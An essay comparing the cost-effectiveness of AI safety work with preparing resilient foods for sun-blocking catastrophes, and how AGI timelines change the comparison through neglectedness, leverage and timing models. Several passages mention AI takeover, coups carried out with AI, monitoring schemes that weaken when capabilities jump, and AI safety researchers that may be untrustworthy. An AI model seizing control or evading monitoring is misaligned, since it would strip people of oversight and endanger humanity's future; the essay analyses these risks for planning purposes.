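# AI timelines and the cost-effectiveness of AI safety compared with preparing food for global catastrophes

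## What is being compared and how cost-effectiveness is measured

AI safety is the field that tries to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of its work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people who plan around it use an *AI timeline*, a probability distribution over the arrival date. The date matters to anyone deciding whether to give money or devote a career to AI safety, because the work only helps if it is finished in time. A grant made thirty years before AGI could easily do a very different amount of good from one made three years before.

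AI safety also competes with other ways of lowering the probability of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. One is preparing for a *sun-blocking catastrophe*, in which smoke or dust from a nuclear war, large eruption or asteroid impact cuts sunlight for years and ruins harvests. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared the two causes in a simulation and ranked the food work above AI safety. Many people now expect AGI sooner than they did then. This raises the questions of whether the value of safety work today depends on when AGI arrives, and whether a change in the expected date can change how existential-risk causes rank.

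### What the money buys

Money spent on AI safety mostly buys research and researchers. A contributor to *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (2021), a thread that Linch Zhang opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, would put marginal money into alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), research on AI governance, and movement-building. Denkenberger and colleagues simplify all this to the cost of adding one researcher to the field for the rest of a career, which they put at $3 million to $10 million.

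Food preparation is meant to address a long shortage. Denkenberger and colleagues cite estimates that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) review simulations in which the world loses up to about 90% of its staple crops in the worst year of a severe nuclear winter. They put existing food stocks at around six months' supply, so a stockpile that covered five to ten years would have to be ten to twenty times as large as today's. Building it would be very expensive and take too long to help in a near-term catastrophe. Building it fast would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

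One quicker measure is for people to eat the crops that now go to livestock and biofuel. García Martínez and colleagues report an estimate that doing this fast, together with rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste, would raise the food supply from 15% to 51% of the calories humanity needs.

*Resilient foods* are meant to fill this gap. They depend little on sunlight, or else producers can scale them up quickly after it dims. García Martínez and colleagues set three conditions: the method must be able to feed a significant portion of the world's population, it must keep producing when resources are scarce, and it must ramp up before stored food runs out. The candidates are less exotic than they sound:

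- Seaweed already grows in dim light, and the surrounding water buffers it against the cold.
- Paper mills can grind wood to pulp, and enzymes then turn the pulp into sugar. The interview *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone* gives his estimate of about a dollar a day to supply all of one person's calories this way.
- Certain bacteria feed on natural gas or hydrogen and yield protein.
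- Simple greenhouses and cool-tolerant crops, moved to places that stay warm enough, also appear on the list in ALLFED's *Resilient food solutions*. ALLFED is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the organisation to which Denkenberger belongs.

The factory-based options need working industry and power. Denkenberger and colleagues expect most of both to survive a sun-blocking catastrophe.

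A donor today would be paying for planning, research and pilot plants, not for the food itself. Engineers know how to make these foods, but according to *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, no pilot study has yet identified the bottlenecks in scaling one up at emergency speed. *Speedrun*, a quick evaluation by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in autumn 2022, describes pilots that could include experiments on how fast and how far production can grow, plans for the ramp-up, some of the infrastructure, and getting the results to governments. Its guess for the cost of a series of pilots is $10 million to $100 million. In the version of their model that draws on a survey, Denkenberger and colleagues allow $26 million to $190 million for planning and research as a whole.

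Famine on this scale probably would not kill everyone. The existential worry is that civilisation could then collapse and never recover, that the trauma could lead to global totalitarianism, or that a later AGI could lock in worse values caused by the disaster.

### The average dollar and the next dollar

The *average* cost-effectiveness of a cause is all the good that spending on it has done, divided by the total spent. Its *marginal* cost-effectiveness is the good that the next dollar does. A donor giving today can't expect the average, because earlier donors have probably already funded the best opportunities. The gap between the two depends on how returns diminish as spending grows.

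A common assumption is *logarithmic returns*. Let *x* be total effort, in dollars or in years of work, and let *S* be success, for instance the probability of avoiding the catastrophe. Then

*S*(*x*) = *a* + *k* ln *x*

where *a* and *k* are constants. Since ln 2*x* = ln *x* + ln 2, every doubling of effort adds the same amount of success, *k* ln 2, whether the total goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve:

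d*S*/d*x* = *k* / *x*

When the total stands at $3 billion, the next dollar is worth a third of what it was worth at $1 billion.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic in a field full of disparate, one-off problems. His evidence includes drug approvals and the history of research progress. Intuitively, if nobody knows whether a problem needs $1 million or $1 billion of work, each doubling of the budget is about as likely as the last to solve it. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and suggests that this is probably in large part because the mathematics is convenient.

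According to the same page, Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. On that curve, the next dollar's value is proportional to *x* to the power −0.375, rather than −1 as with logarithmic returns. Tripling the total then leaves the next dollar with about two thirds of its value, compared with one third under logarithmic returns. The gentler curve therefore reduces any advantage a field has from being less crowded.

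The logarithm also fails at very low and very high spending. It makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, and it allows the probability of success to exceed one. For some kinds of work, returns also rise for a while. Feng gives AI safety laws as an example of a standard that becomes more effective as more places adopt it.

With those warnings, here is how the 2022 paper moves between average and marginal. On the AI side it supposes that about 500 researchers will be at work by the time risky AGI systems exist, and that doubling the total work would avert a further 3% of the bad scenarios. The average over the extra 500 people is 3%/500, or 0.006% each. Under logarithmic returns the first of them is worth more than the last, by enough to put that person at 1/ln 2, or roughly 1.4, times the average. (Five hundred careers at the paper's mean of $6 million come to $3 billion, and $3 billion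 is also the total at which it values the next safety dollar.)

The gap is much wider for resilient foods because so little has been spent on them. Denkenberger and colleagues put direct spending so far at under $1 million and consider a programme of about $100 million. Over that range, the average dollar does about ln 100 ≈ 4.6 times as much good as the last one. The next dollar spent now does 100 times as much good as the last, or a little over 20 times as much as the average. The paper's text gives the ratio of the next dollar to the average as about five, but its results table gives 20, which is consistent with the formula.

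### Neglectedness

In *k*/*x*, *k* reflects how large and tractable the problem is, and *x* is the total effort devoted to it. A *neglected* cause is one with a small *x*. Suppose total effort is $3 billion on AI safety and $100 million on resilient foods. Food preparation could then have a *k* 30 times smaller and still be as cost-effective at the margin. If total effort on resilient foods were only $1 million, its *k* could be 3,000 times smaller. Denkenberger and colleagues can therefore accept that AGI is the more important risk and still favour food preparation.

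A neglected cause is still a bad buy if its *k* is tiny. How neglected a cause appears also depends on which spending is counted in *x*. Companies have spent money on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for commercial reasons, and Denkenberger and colleagues say that tens of millions of dollars of it could count as catastrophe preparation. Counting $30 million in *x* instead of $1 million cuts the value of the next dollar by 97%. The researchers reply that other things would be funded first, such as making sure that the right people hear about resilient foods in a crisis, and that these are cheap and still undone. That seems a fair reply for the first few million dollars, but it doesn't help much with the rest of the $100 million, where they accept that the commercial spending is relevant.

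### Dollars per one-in-a-million reduction

This report compares the two causes by the cost of lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a million, or 0.0001 percentage points. The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls this amount of risk a "microdoom". With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 present lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

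Many sources instead quote a cost per 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Dividing that cost by 100 gives the cost per one-in-a-million reduction. Rethink Priorities estimates that food pilots would cost $260 million per 0.01 percentage points, or $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction. The author calls the estimate extremely rough, and its 70% interval runs from $22,000 to $27 million per one-in-a-million reduction.

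The figures in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* are only a rough guide to whether $2.6 million is cheap. Zhang was comfortable funding work at around $1 million per one-in-a-million reduction, leaned towards time-sensitive grants at $3 million, and leaned against funding anything at $10 million. He later described these numbers as off-the-cuff and not robust. Other contributors gave figures from about $250,000 upwards.

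The unit can also be applied to careers, where it shows the effect of neglectedness. One model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that a safety workforce of 100,000 would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns as the workforce grows. At the field's size of about 350 people, one more career would avert 49 microdooms. If the field grew to 3,500 with everything else fixed, the figure would drop to about 5. The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and the 20 points are an assumption, so the tenfold drop is more informative than either number.

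The unit measures absolute changes in risk, so a drop from 20% to 10% counts the same as a drop from 70% to 60%. It also needs a time window. A commenter on the microdoom post points out that two people who agree on how much some work lowers risk over the next few decades can still disagree a hundredfold about its effect on total risk if they disagree about how long the dangerous period lasts.

The third problem is partial losses, which matter more for food than for AI. Denkenberger and colleagues measure the share of humanity's long-run potential that a catastrophe destroys, so a 1% chance of losing a tenth of the future counts as 0.1 percentage points. Zhang's thread counts only catastrophes that destroy more than half of the future's value, so it would exclude the same event. An AGI catastrophe, as the 2022 paper describes it, would probably mean extinction or something close to it, whereas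 a nuclear winter might leave most of the future intact. Converting the paper's results into dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk therefore means assuming that losing a small share of the future for certain is as bad as an equally small chance of losing all of it.

### Where the arrival date comes in

The date of AGI affects the value of both safety work and food preparations. For safety, the relevant *x* is the total work done by the time AGI arrives. If AGI comes sooner, less work accumulates, so *x* is smaller and the next dollar is worth more, as long as it can still produce usable research in time. For food, if the yearly risk is constant, the value of a preparation made today is roughly proportional to the number of years it protects people. Denkenberger and colleagues expect AGI to cut those years short whether it goes well or badly, because it would either bring technology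 good enough to cope with failed harvests or destroy humanity. If twenty useful years become five, the preparation keeps about a quarter of its value. Both effects favour safety when timelines shorten. But if shorter timelines also draw more money into safety, *x* rises and the next dollar spent on safety is worth less.

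## Arguments about when safety work does the most good

The arrival date matters for reasons other than its effect on *x*. Someone who works on AI safety just before AGI knows much more about the problem than someone who worked on it thirty years earlier, but some projects need most of those thirty years to produce results. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) described five such effects, of which one favours working late and four favour working early.

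### Ord's five effects

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, which means that people who do the work early have a poorer idea of what is needed than they would later. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

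*Course setting* means finding out that a whole effort is going the wrong way. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, more people get the wrong training each year, so the discovery is worth more the sooner it comes.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains that need little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Ord's example for organisations is a charity that learns to raise $1,000,000 a year, up from $10,000.

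*Growth* means using labour now to produce more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year will buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thinks an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, until most easily reached people have joined. He adds that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

*Serial depth* applies when one step has to finish before the next can start, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. If a research problem has five two-year steps, hiring five times as many people won't solve it in two years. Ord is least certain about this effect. The business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most, so they are only weak evidence for starting decades ahead.

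He also guessed at the size of these differences, calling it "quite plausible" in 2014 that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the direct research for later.

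Ord based that advice on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the sample. This left 25 to 35 years. In 2026 his own median for *transformative AI* was 2038, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He uses the term for AI that could take over the world and is at least doubling the rate of scientific progress. The definitions differ, but the date has hardly moved, while the time left has more than halved. By Ord's reasoning, the balance should therefore have shifted considerably towards direct research, and someone who expects AGI in three years should shift it much further.

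Commenters saw problems with the advice even for 2014. They argued that a movement needs real research to form around, since one that only talks about research will attract people who like talking about it. They also argued that people learn things from hands-on work that they can't learn from planning. Ord had partly allowed for this. He accepted that early research can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and help with fundraising, but he counted these benefits as course setting or growth. That makes the advice harder to test, because a supporter of almost any early research project could call it growth.

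Another commenter pointed out that people working on safety now will have done a larger share of the total work if AI arrives early, assuming that safety work is going to expand a lot. This may be a reason to do direct research now even if AGI is probably far off.

### The case for planning around early arrival

That commenter's point was about *leverage*, the expected impact of a unit of work if AGI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill use the word this way in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. To decide what to do, a planner multiplies the leverage at each date by that date's probability. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 10% chance and thinks a year of work would do 20 times as much good in that case as it would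 if AGI arrived later. Early arrival, though unlikely, then accounts for about 70% of the work's expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

The first reason to expect safety work to have high leverage if AI arrives early is that the field would still be neglected. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If total effort on AI safety grew at those rates for ten years, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an additional dollar would fall by the same factor.

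Early and late dates also differ because nobody can prepare for a date after it has passed. Suppose a fixed team of 100 people thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If the team splits its first decade evenly between the two dates, the early date gets 500 person-years of preparation and the late date gets 1,500, because the whole team will spend the second decade on the late date if AGI hasn't arrived. To prepare equally for both, the team would have to spend its entire first decade on the early date. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney calls this option value, meaning that it is easier to switch from early-arrival plans to late-arrival plans than the reverse. He makes an exception for projects such as community building, which take years and can't be rushed at the end.

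Early AGI would also be easier to picture. It would probably come from one of today's leading companies, using methods like today's, under a government that already exists. The nearsightedness Ord describes is therefore a much smaller problem when preparing for AGI in 2028 than in 2045. Forethought adds that many safety researchers now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. These researchers would probably have less influence if a government project or a Chinese company were ahead.

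The last reason is that risk is probably higher if AGI comes early, so there is more of it to remove. If AI automates its own research soon, Forethought expects it to improve faster afterwards. Improvements in software take effect more quickly than improvements in chip design or production, and AI will probably automate the software work first. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these plans work less well when capabilities jump. However, AGI that arrives soon is especially likely to be trained on human text, as current models are, so it may be safer than AGI built some other way. Training on human text gives models a deep understanding of human values, and a system that had learned only by winning strategy games would probably be much harder to make safe. Taylor and MacAskill still think overall risk is quite likely lower if AGI comes late.

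### The case for planning around late arrival

Many useful projects are too slow to help much if AGI arrives in two years. Founding a research field, negotiating a treaty and rising to a senior government post all take five years or more. Supporting a candidate for state office makes sense mainly if the candidate has time to reach national office.

The field also has many young people. A student who would be a senior official or lead a research group in 2040 may have little to contribute by 2028, so that person has more leverage if AI arrives late. The reverse may be true for someone who already advises a government or works at a leading AI company. Delaney suggests that people in such positions concentrate on early arrival and high-school students on late arrival, even if they all agree on how likely each is.

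A less obvious argument is that early arrival may be nearly hopeless. Suppose that the probability of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *z* is how well prepared the world is. The curve is S-shaped: it is flat when success is very unlikely, steep in the middle and flat again when success is nearly certain. Its slope is

d*p*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, at a 5% chance. Work that raises *z* by 0.1 would therefore move the probability from 50% to about 52.5%, but only from 5% to about 5.5%. If the chance of success is 5% when AI arrives early and 50% when it arrives late, the same progress raises that chance roughly five times as much in the late case.

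Neglectedness pulls in the opposite direction, and it is possible to combine the two. If preparedness *z* has logarithmic returns to total effort *x*, the value of the next dollar is

d*p*/d*x* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *k* / *x*

Early arrival at 5% would match late arrival at 50% only if its *x* were a bit less than a fifth as large. A field growing at 25% a year takes a little over seven years to expand slightly more than fivefold, and one growing at 10% takes about seventeen. On these assumptions, a planner comparing 2028 with 2045 could easily find that neglectedness outweighs the lower chance of success, but one comparing 2028 with 2032 would not.

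The result also depends on how pessimistic the planner is. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AGI comes early and a 95% chance if it comes late gets the reverse ranking from the same curve, because *p*(1 − *p*) is as small at 95% as at 5%. Delaney argues that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall should concentrate on unusually early arrival, where they should expect most of the danger, while people who think it very likely may do better to work on the late scenarios in which the world has a real chance. He doesn't claim to know how all the considerations balance overall. The logistic shape is itself an assumption, chosen because it is simple and stays between zero and one.

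### Forethought's estimates

Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development (R&D). This milestone is narrower than AGI as defined earlier.

- **End of 2027.** A leading US company probably gets there first, and capabilities then rise quickly. The world looks much as it does today, with no binding international agreements on AI. The safety community is fairly rich but can't spend most of its money well in the time available.
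- **End of 2035.** The US is still more likely to lead, but China has a substantial chance. Governments and firms have had about a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 case.
- **End of 2045.** China and the US are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had almost twenty more years to learn and save. There may also be a period in which it can put large amounts of human-level AI labour to work.

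Taylor and MacAskill then distinguish two ways of doing good. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale where a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is *P* × *V*. *Takeover impact* is the value gained by raising *P*, which equals the increase in *P* multiplied by *V*. *Trajectory impact* is the value gained by raising *V*, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI, and equals the increase in *V* multiplied by *P*.

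People who argue that early arrival has more leverage usually look only at how much they can raise *P*. Taylor and MacAskill think that *V* may also vary a lot with the date. They each estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on having avoided a takeover and on the rows above it:

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
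| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No major failure of reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

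In the first row, "extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive lead over all rivals, and a 22% chance of a coup if it has that lead. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and about a 50% chance that extreme concentration follows. These estimates imply a 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, chance of extreme concentration, and a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2045 she thinks a US coup is much less likely, but puts the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at 50%.

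Taylor and MacAskill both find that *V* is highest for 2035. Taylor's figure for 2035 is 29% above her figure for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% above his. So cutting takeover risk by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035 would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation comes in 2027. The published note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157. Correcting this lowers her estimate of 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75% and doesn't change the ranking of the years.

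Forethought finds it plausible that early arrival meets this threshold for people who already know the field and can start direct work at once. Overall, it thinks work against takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away, with direct work most useful near the short end of that range and money near the long end. If automation comes soon, tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well because there would be little time to start projects or train people. For work that raises *V*, Forethought tentatively favours dates more than ten years away, because *P* is probably higher then, though it is unclear whether *V* becomes easier or harder to raise.

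The advice about money matters most for a comparison with resilient foods, because the two causes compete mainly for donations. It suggests that earlier AGI could make a skilled safety researcher's time more valuable without making a large donation more valuable. *P* and *V* also affect the value of food preparation. A civilisation that survives a nuclear winter before AGI still has to avoid a takeover, so saving it is worth *P* × *V*, whereas preventing a takeover that would otherwise have happened is worth *V*. This lowers the value of the food work by a tenth if *P* is 90% and by half if *P* is 50%.

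Taylor and MacAskill don't trust their numbers much, and Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". Before doing the exercise, they both thought that *V* would probably be higher in worlds where AGI came late. Afterwards they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put *V* highest for early arrival. Their disagreement about the size of *V* is also far larger than any difference between dates, since Taylor's figure for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's. The ratios between dates could still be right if each of them is too optimistic or too pessimistic by a consistent factor, but guesses are unlikely to be that consistent. The formula seems more useful than the particular values, and Taylor and MacAskill say much the same.

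### "Broad Timelines" and the reply to it

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argued that nobody should plan around a single date. His own 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI ran from 3 to 100 years away. He thought governments were doing too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk might be focusing on it too much and neglecting projects that take five years or more.

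Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to having much influence. He gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. He accepted that direct work now has a further advantage because of neglectedness, and that this can matter more than the 20% loss. Even so, he guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for both timelines and neglectedness.

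Ord also gave two examples of slow projects from his own life. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AGI might have been too close, but he is glad he wrote it. He chose both examples after they had succeeded, so they show that slow projects can achieve a great deal but are weak evidence of how often they do.

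Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance of full automation of AI R&D at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In addition to the arguments from neglectedness, higher risk and familiar conditions, he argued that people think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to carry over fairly well to a later one, and better than work aimed at late arrival would carry over to an earlier one.

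A little algebra shows how much turns on each of these points. Let *q* be the chance that AGI arrives before a slow project is finished, and let *L* be the leverage of early arrival relative to late arrival. A quick project is worth *L* if AGI comes early and 1 if it comes late, assuming that the work carries over fully. A slow project is worth nothing if AGI comes early and *m* if it comes late. The slow project is the better choice when

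*m* > 1 + *L* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

If there is no difference in leverage, the slow project has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick one with Ord's *q* of 20%, and twice as good with Greenblatt's 50%. (Their milestones differ, so the comparison is rough.) If early arrival has three times the leverage, the slow project has to be 1.75 times as good on Ord's probability and 4 times as good on Greenblatt's. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. That would be more than enough on his own probabilities, but it might not be enough on Greenblatt's.

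In the later interview with Wiblin, Ord moved closer to Greenblatt. He agreed that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete, more neglected and directed at the period when society is least prepared. He also accepted that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value. He still rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, because a project with 10 or 100 times the impact could easily make up for such a loss. In the formula, a tenfold advantage is enough even if *q* is 50% and *L* is 5. Their main disagreement is over how common such projects are, and neither offers data on this.

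Some work is also useful across a wider range of AGI arrival dates. Research on how to inspect today's models would probably help if AGI arrived in 2028, and also in 2040 if companies still build AI in a similar way. Outreach to school pupils would be almost useless if AGI arrived in 2028. Multiplier's newsletter post *Timelines to what?* (2026) describes a master's degree as a fairly flexible option because it is useful in many situations, provided AGI doesn't arrive first. Research aimed specifically at late arrival does worse because it is less neglected and depends on guesses about what AI development will look like by then.

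Quick work can also do harm if AGI turns out to be far away. AI companies can use the belief that AGI is coming soon to justify building it themselves before someone less careful does. People who predict early AGI may lose credibility if it doesn't arrive when they said it would, and Ord worries that governments would then ignore them when it mattered. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small.

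Ord recommends that the field as a whole keep a portfolio in which people specialise, so that they don't all bet on the same AI timeline. He thinks those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. To decide where the next dollar should go, a donor also needs to know which part of the portfolio is short of money.

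### When AI can do the safety research

Most of these arguments assume that people do the research. If AI systems become able to do safety research some time before they become dangerous, they might finish in weeks what would have taken a human team ten years, which would seem to make slow human projects pointless.

*Which questions can't we punt* quantifies this effect. Suppose there is a probability *r* that AI will later do so much work on a topic that anything people do on it today makes no difference. Under logarithmic returns, the next unit of work on that topic is worth (1 − *r*) × *k*/*x*. A fixed budget does the most good when this value is the same for every topic, so for equally important topics, the amount of work *x* should be proportional to 1 − *r*. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as one with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance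 should get a tenth. According to the post, the probability is unlikely to reach 90% often, so the effect is one consideration among several and doesn't rule any topic out.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) is more favourable to slow research, arguing that unfinished human work can guide the research of future AI systems. If people have developed a line of research far enough to state its problems clearly, they can ask an AI to continue it. Without that start, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about which problems matter. The argument applies best to theory that people may not finish for decades, such as agent foundations, the study of what goals and rational choice mean for an artificial agent. It applies less to work with near-term uses, such as AI control (methods for getting useful work safely from a model that may not be trustworthy).

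One commenter on the post guessed that early arrival still makes long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. The same commenter worried that a flawed research programme could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another commenter thought that the AI needed for this job would be untrustworthy, which would defeat the purpose.

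It is possible to put both answers into one expression. The factor 1 − *r* treats work that AI overtakes as worthless. If such work instead keeps a fraction *s* of its value as a starting point, the factor becomes

1 − *r*(1 − *s*)

With *r* at 90%, the result is the tenth calculated above if *s* is zero, about a fifth if *s* is 10%, and just over a half if *s* is 50%. So even a modest value as a starting point makes a noticeable difference for the topics that AI is most likely to take over, but hardly any for the rest. The commenter's guess of a factor of ten would correspond to an *s* of about 10%, but nobody seems to have measured *s*.

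Donors also have a reason to hold money back until AI systems can do safety research. Forethought notes that hiring people is slow, whereas a funder who can buy one competent AI worker can immediately buy thousands of equal skill. A large sum could then quickly fund a large amount of safety research. Forethought expects the period in which this is possible to last longer if AGI comes late, because progress would then probably be slower.

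Commenters on the 2025 post disagreed about whether donors could buy that labour when it matters. One side expected at least one leading company to keep selling access to models nearly as good as its best, as companies do now. The other expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could speed it up. In that case, much would depend on the companies' own safety work. Companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety work at the critical time, but according to the summary of Wiblin's interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, none has committed to a specific fraction.

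## A formula for work aimed at early and at late arrival

Neglectedness favours work aimed at early arrival, while late arrival leaves time to build up the field. Deciding which matters more requires numbers. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives two short formulas and some estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone at the time agreed AGI was much more likely to come late than soon, but he wanted to know whether work aimed at early arrival might still be the better choice.

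He split AI safety into two problems:

- *S* (soon): people first have to deal with roughly human-level AGI within the next 20 years.
- *L* (later): people first have to deal with it 20 to 70 years from now.

He left out later dates because today's work probably matters less for them. He set the boundary at 20 years because he had the impression that the useful strategies start to differ there, but a different boundary wouldn't change the formulas. In a forum discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked him what work on *S* would look like. He suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AGI, working out how to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI systems can easily learn them. He added that all of these could turn out to be useless.

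### The first model

Let *X* stand for either problem. The formula uses five quantities:

- *p*(*X*) is the probability that humanity will face *X*.
- *m*(*X*) is the probability that one more unit of work on *X* solves it.
- *v*(*X*) is the expected value of that unit of work.
- *r*(*X*) is all the relevant work that people will have done on *X* by the time they need a solution.
- *n*(*X*) is how relevant work done today is, compared with work done just before AGI arrives. It is a discount for nearsightedness.

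Extra work only helps if the problem comes up and the work solves it, so

*v*(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × *m*(*X*)

With logarithmic returns, another unit's chance of success is proportional to one over the final total, including work nobody has done yet. A researcher starting now may be joining a small field, but if she doesn't change what anyone else does later, her effect is to make the final total slightly larger. Today's unit also counts for only *n*(*X*) of a unit done at the end. So *m*(*X*) is proportional to *n*(*X*)/*r*(*X*), and dividing one problem by the other gives

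*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

The last fraction is inverted because more total work makes each extra unit less valuable. A result above 1 favours work aimed at early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt collected these estimates from his colleagues:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
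| *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

If *S* and *L* are the only possibilities, a ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of early arrival. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival is worth about three times as much as one aimed at late arrival. The factor of ten for total work outweighs the lower probability of early arrival.

There are very few of these estimates, and they all come from one institute. The eight people who estimated the probabilities discussed them first, while the five estimates of each of the other ratios were made without discussion. The product of the lowest figures is 0.12, and the product of the highest is 153. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's could change a definite preference for work aimed at early arrival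 into a definite preference for work aimed at late arrival.

Nobody knows the total amount of work, *r*, that each problem will receive, so the value of the next unit depends on the average of 1/*r*, which isn't the same as one over the average of *r*. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 10 or 30 units. The average total is 20, but the average of 1/10 and 1/30 is 1/15, so the next unit is worth as much as if the total were 15. The cases in which little work gets done count for more. *L* covers fifty years, and the total could be very different at the two ends of that period, so a simple average of *r*(*L*) would make work on *L* look less valuable than it is.

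### The second model

The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think this is accurate, because a good paper can attract researchers, who then attract more. His second model assumes the other extreme, that total work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the attention the problem has already received. If someone raises the total by 1% today, the total when AGI arrives will also be 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

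Let *h*(*X*) be all the work on *X* up to now. One extra unit raises the total by a proportion of 1/*h*(*X*), and the total keeps that proportional increase. Under logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whether the total is small or large. The arrival date therefore stops mattering, except through its probability:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)]

Five colleagues estimated *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median estimate gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

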